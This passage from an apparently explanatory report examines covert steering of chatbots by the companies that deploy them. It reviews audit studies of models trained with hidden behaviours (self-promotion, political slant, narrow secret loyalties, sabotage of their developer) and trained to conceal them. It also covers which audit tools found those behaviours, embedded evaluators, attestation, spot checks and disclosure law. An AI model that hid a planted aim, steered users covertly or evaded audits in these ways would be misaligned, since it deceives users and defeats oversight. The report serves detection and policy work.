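Searching the training data and reading the model's internals were key to winning. In one run, the auditor began to suspect from the internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by asking it questions. The recommendations were not sponsored, but an auditor could look for a sponsored product in the same way.

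Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models, each of which had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to confess it. Several of these behaviours would suit a deployer. One model subtly promoted itself, another favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. An AI auditor wrote 25,000 tokens (roughly 19,000 words) while investigating each model, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

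| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A tool that alters the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper that starts the model's replies for it | 51.6% |
| A helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that has the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

Tools that read or alter a model's internals did worse overall than the three helpers, and the "honesty" tool did harm by making models admit to faults they didn't have. The auditors who did best therefore never looked inside the model, but they still needed more access than a customer gets. Consumer chatbots don't normally let people write the start of a reply or switch off the chat format.

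The auditor reliably found self-promotion using chat alone, since it appeared in ordinary answers. Chat was much less effective for finding opposition to AI regulation, which appeared only when the right subject came up. In one version of the model that opposed regulation, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a tool that sorts the model's internal activity into recognisable topics, and 15 with either of two helpers.

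How the researchers planted the behaviour affected success as much as the tools did. Average success was 51.3% for models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models that learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training. A deployer that wanted to train in a preference would probably use example conversations, so the lower figure may be the better guide.

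A loyalty that appears only in narrow circumstances is even harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to serve a particular politician's interests in certain situations and to behave normally otherwise. Auditors who could only question the models found nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about, and usually failed even then. An AI reviewer that read samples of the training data picked out planted examples, even when they were a small share of the data. Lamerton and Roger did not test methods that examine the models' internals, and they warn that a more sophisticated attacker could disguise the training data.

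Auditors do better when a model isn't hiding anything. In a blind test reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared both harmless ones. None of the three had been trained to conceal the sabotage.

### How a real deployer differs

Auditing was easier in these experiments than it would be with a deployer that had something to hide, because the auditors knew there might be a planted aim and the company that planted it gave them honest access. Sheshadri and colleagues add that their narrow extra training may leave clearer traces in a model than an aim that develops more diffusely. A real deployer could also choose which files to hand over, or steer through the search system without changing the model.

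In other ways a real deployer would be easier to catch. Lamerton and Roger's auditors did better once they knew whom the model served, and an auditor of a commercial chatbot can start by suspecting the company, its owner, its investors and its advertisers. Real steering may also involve contracts, invoices or disgruntled employees, which an aim planted for an experiment lacks. A paid recommendation needs at least some way for the money to arrive. An accountant might therefore quickly find evidence of covert steering that a specialist in model internals would miss.

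### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing is too late and too narrow, partly because many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside their companies.

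Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

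OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of the pledge.

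None of the published plans lists commercial or political steering by the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months at OpenAI on four questions, all about whether models subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* comes closest to covering it. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. A sponsored answer might count as manipulation if one of those tests included it.

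The gap exists because these evaluators are worried about a different problem. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concerns models that covertly subvert their developers. When a developer covertly steers users, the model does what the developer wants, and the user is deceived.

The access alone could be enough to find such steering. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can follow decisions about how models are built and deployed, and talk to employees. They can also compare what a company publishes with what it says internally. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while a private version of the report, which METR read, said it was plausible that AI had more than doubled it. An evaluator could check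 a promise about adverts against internal documents in the same way.

But a METR evaluator working inside Anthropic or OpenAI would see only part of the market. A retailer that builds a shopping assistant on one of these companies' models writes its own system prompt and signs its own contracts with manufacturers, and METR will have no evaluator at the retailer to examine them.

Funding is another weakness. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

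### Proving what is running

An inspection is of little use if the deployer shows the inspector one system prompt and gives users another. Under one proposed safeguard, the inspector examines the model, the instructions and the software that runs them, then publishes a hash of each. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and altering a single character of the file changes the hash. A security chip in each server measures what the server has loaded and signs a statement of the result, a process called remote attestation. The user's app compares this statement with the published hashes and sends the user's question only if they match.

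Apple similarly designed its Private Cloud Compute service so that its devices send requests to a server only after verifying that it runs publicly listed software. The hash also partly protects trade secrets, because it lets outsiders confirm that a prompt hasn't changed without letting them read it.

The method proves that the software matches the version the inspector approved, but it doesn't prove that the software is fair. Users must also trust the chip's maker and the app that does the checking. Search results and product lists change by the minute, so a deployer could bias the selection of documents that reach the model without altering any file the inspector approved. Each update to the model or prompt also needs a new inspection, because a match with an uninspected version gives users no assurance.

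A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip. It proves mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, and it reveals nothing else about the model. For a large model, generating the proof takes far more computing than generating the answer, so it is impractical for every conversation.

Spot checks are cheaper. The deployer records each answer with everything needed to reproduce it, and the inspector reruns a random sample on the approved system. If the deployer secretly used another system for a share $f$ of answers, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of $n$ is

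$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If 1% of a deployer's answers are steered, a random sample of 300 answers from its log has a 95% chance of including at least one steered answer. This works only if the log is complete, since a deployer could leave out the steered conversations. Giving users a signed receipt for each answer would let them check that theirs was in the log.

### What the law requires

Two hypothetical cases show when the law requires disclosure. In the first, the maker of vacuum cleaner A secretly pays a company to have its chatbot recommend A. In the second, the company's owner secretly instructs the chatbot to make rent control look bad, and nobody pays for it. Courts have hardly begun to apply disclosure rules to chatbots, so several of the conclusions about these cases are predictions.

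| Rule | Hidden payment for model A | Hidden instruction on rent control |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Requires only an AI notice | Requires only an AI notice |
| EU consumer law | Very probably illegal | Not covered |
| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Not covered | Doubtful |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Probably illegal | Probably legal, unless the company promised neutrality |
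| US federal purchasing rules of 2025 | Not covered | Barred, but only in LLMs that federal agencies buy |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under further conditions, so it may not settle either case. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

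Paying \$50 too much for a vacuum cleaner is hardly significant harm. A regulator might add up the losses of a million buyers, since the article also mentions harm to groups, but that argument is untested. It is hard even to say how a voter persuaded about rent control would be harmed. The ban fits better if a chatbot steers someone towards a dangerous medicine or a ruinous loan.

Article 50, which became applicable on August 2, 2026, requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Both companies could comply by showing a banner and still steer users. The experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed that such a notice does not reduce persuasion.

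Older consumer law covers the vacuum cleaner case better. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans search results that don't clearly disclose payments for a higher ranking, and its definition of ranking applies whatever technology presents the products. It also treats hiding the commercial intent of a practice as misleading if doing so is likely to affect what a consumer buys. The directive doesn't apply to the rent control case, because the company isn't selling anything.

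Regulation 2024/900 requires political adverts in the EU to carry a label and name their sponsor. Advertisers who use personal data to target people must also explain the main criteria. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots, but they recommend its approach as a model for rules that do. The regulation's definition of political advertising covers messages spread "by any means", so a lawyer might argue that a party paying for favourable answers is buying an advert. The argument is weaker for an owner who expresses their own opinion through a chatbot.

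In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices. The FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Advice that appears independent but involves a hidden payment fits this description well. LendEDU, a website that compared loans, called its information objective and unbiased. The FTC alleged that the site let companies buy higher places in its rankings, and LendEDU paid \$350,000 in a 2020 settlement.

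The LendEDU case suggests that a company takes on a legal risk when it advertises its impartiality. If OpenAI sold influence over ChatGPT's answers, its promise not to do so would be useful evidence against it. The same reasoning could apply to the rent control case if the company had promised political neutrality, although the two sides could argue at length over what "neutral" means. Without such a promise, the company could probably claim constitutional free speech protection. US election law requires disclaimers on some paid political messages online, but nobody has paid for the messages in the rent control case.

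The US federal purchasing rules are the only rules in the table aimed at hidden political instructions. As DiGiuseppe and Robison note, President Trump issued an order on "woke AI" in July 2025, and Reuters reported in December that companies selling AI to the government would have to measure its political bias. Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into an LLM's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt or test results. The rules do not protect a member of the public who uses the same company's chatbot at home.

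### Objections to disclosure rules

Companies object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Anthropic gives this and the risk of helping malicious users as reasons for showing material to evaluators instead of publishing it. The objection is somewhat persuasive for training methods and long system prompts, but very weak for the fact that matters most to a shopper, because disclosing that "the maker of model A pays us" reveals nothing about how the AI works.

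A deployer can also lie. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that an intent disclosure depends on what the deployer reports, and conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. A false notice could be worse than none, because a user who reads "no company has paid to influence this answer" has a reason to stop looking for signs of payment.

Neutrality rules risk letting the government do the steering instead. The 2025 order demands neutrality but takes a position in a political dispute by naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. The results of political slant audits also depend on the questions asked, so an agency could pick a test that a disfavoured company fails. A company that uses one model for all its customers might then adjust everyone's answers to keep a federal contract. China's rules on "core socialist values" take state steering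 much further than the American order, which only governs what the government buys and lets vendors comply through disclosure.

### When a certificate earns too much trust

An honest deployer might seek an inspector's certificate to prove its honesty. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 advisers steer their users, half through the system prompt and half through training or search. Inspectors read only system prompts and catch 40 of the 50 advisers that steer that way. They certify the remaining 960 advisers, 60 of which are steering. A certificate should therefore raise a user's confidence that an adviser is honest from 90% to about 94%.

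A user who takes "certified neutral" at face value might become 99% sure that the adviser is neutral instead. In the formal model of mild steering, a user who starts at 94% needs about 540 answers on average to become suspicious, and one who starts at 99% needs about 920. The certificate would then delay suspicion of the 60 steering advisers that passed. If deployers learn what the inspectors read and move all their steering elsewhere, every adviser passes and users learn nothing from the certificate, but they may trust it just as much.

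People may also assume that a certificate covers things nobody inspected, much as participants in the experiment by Amaddio and colleagues took a fact-checker's accuracy as a sign that it was unbiased. A report that a model doesn't sabotage its developer could similarly reassure people about the model's shopping advice. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. This offers some protection against such misreadings, provided that users learn of the limits as well as the favorable findings.
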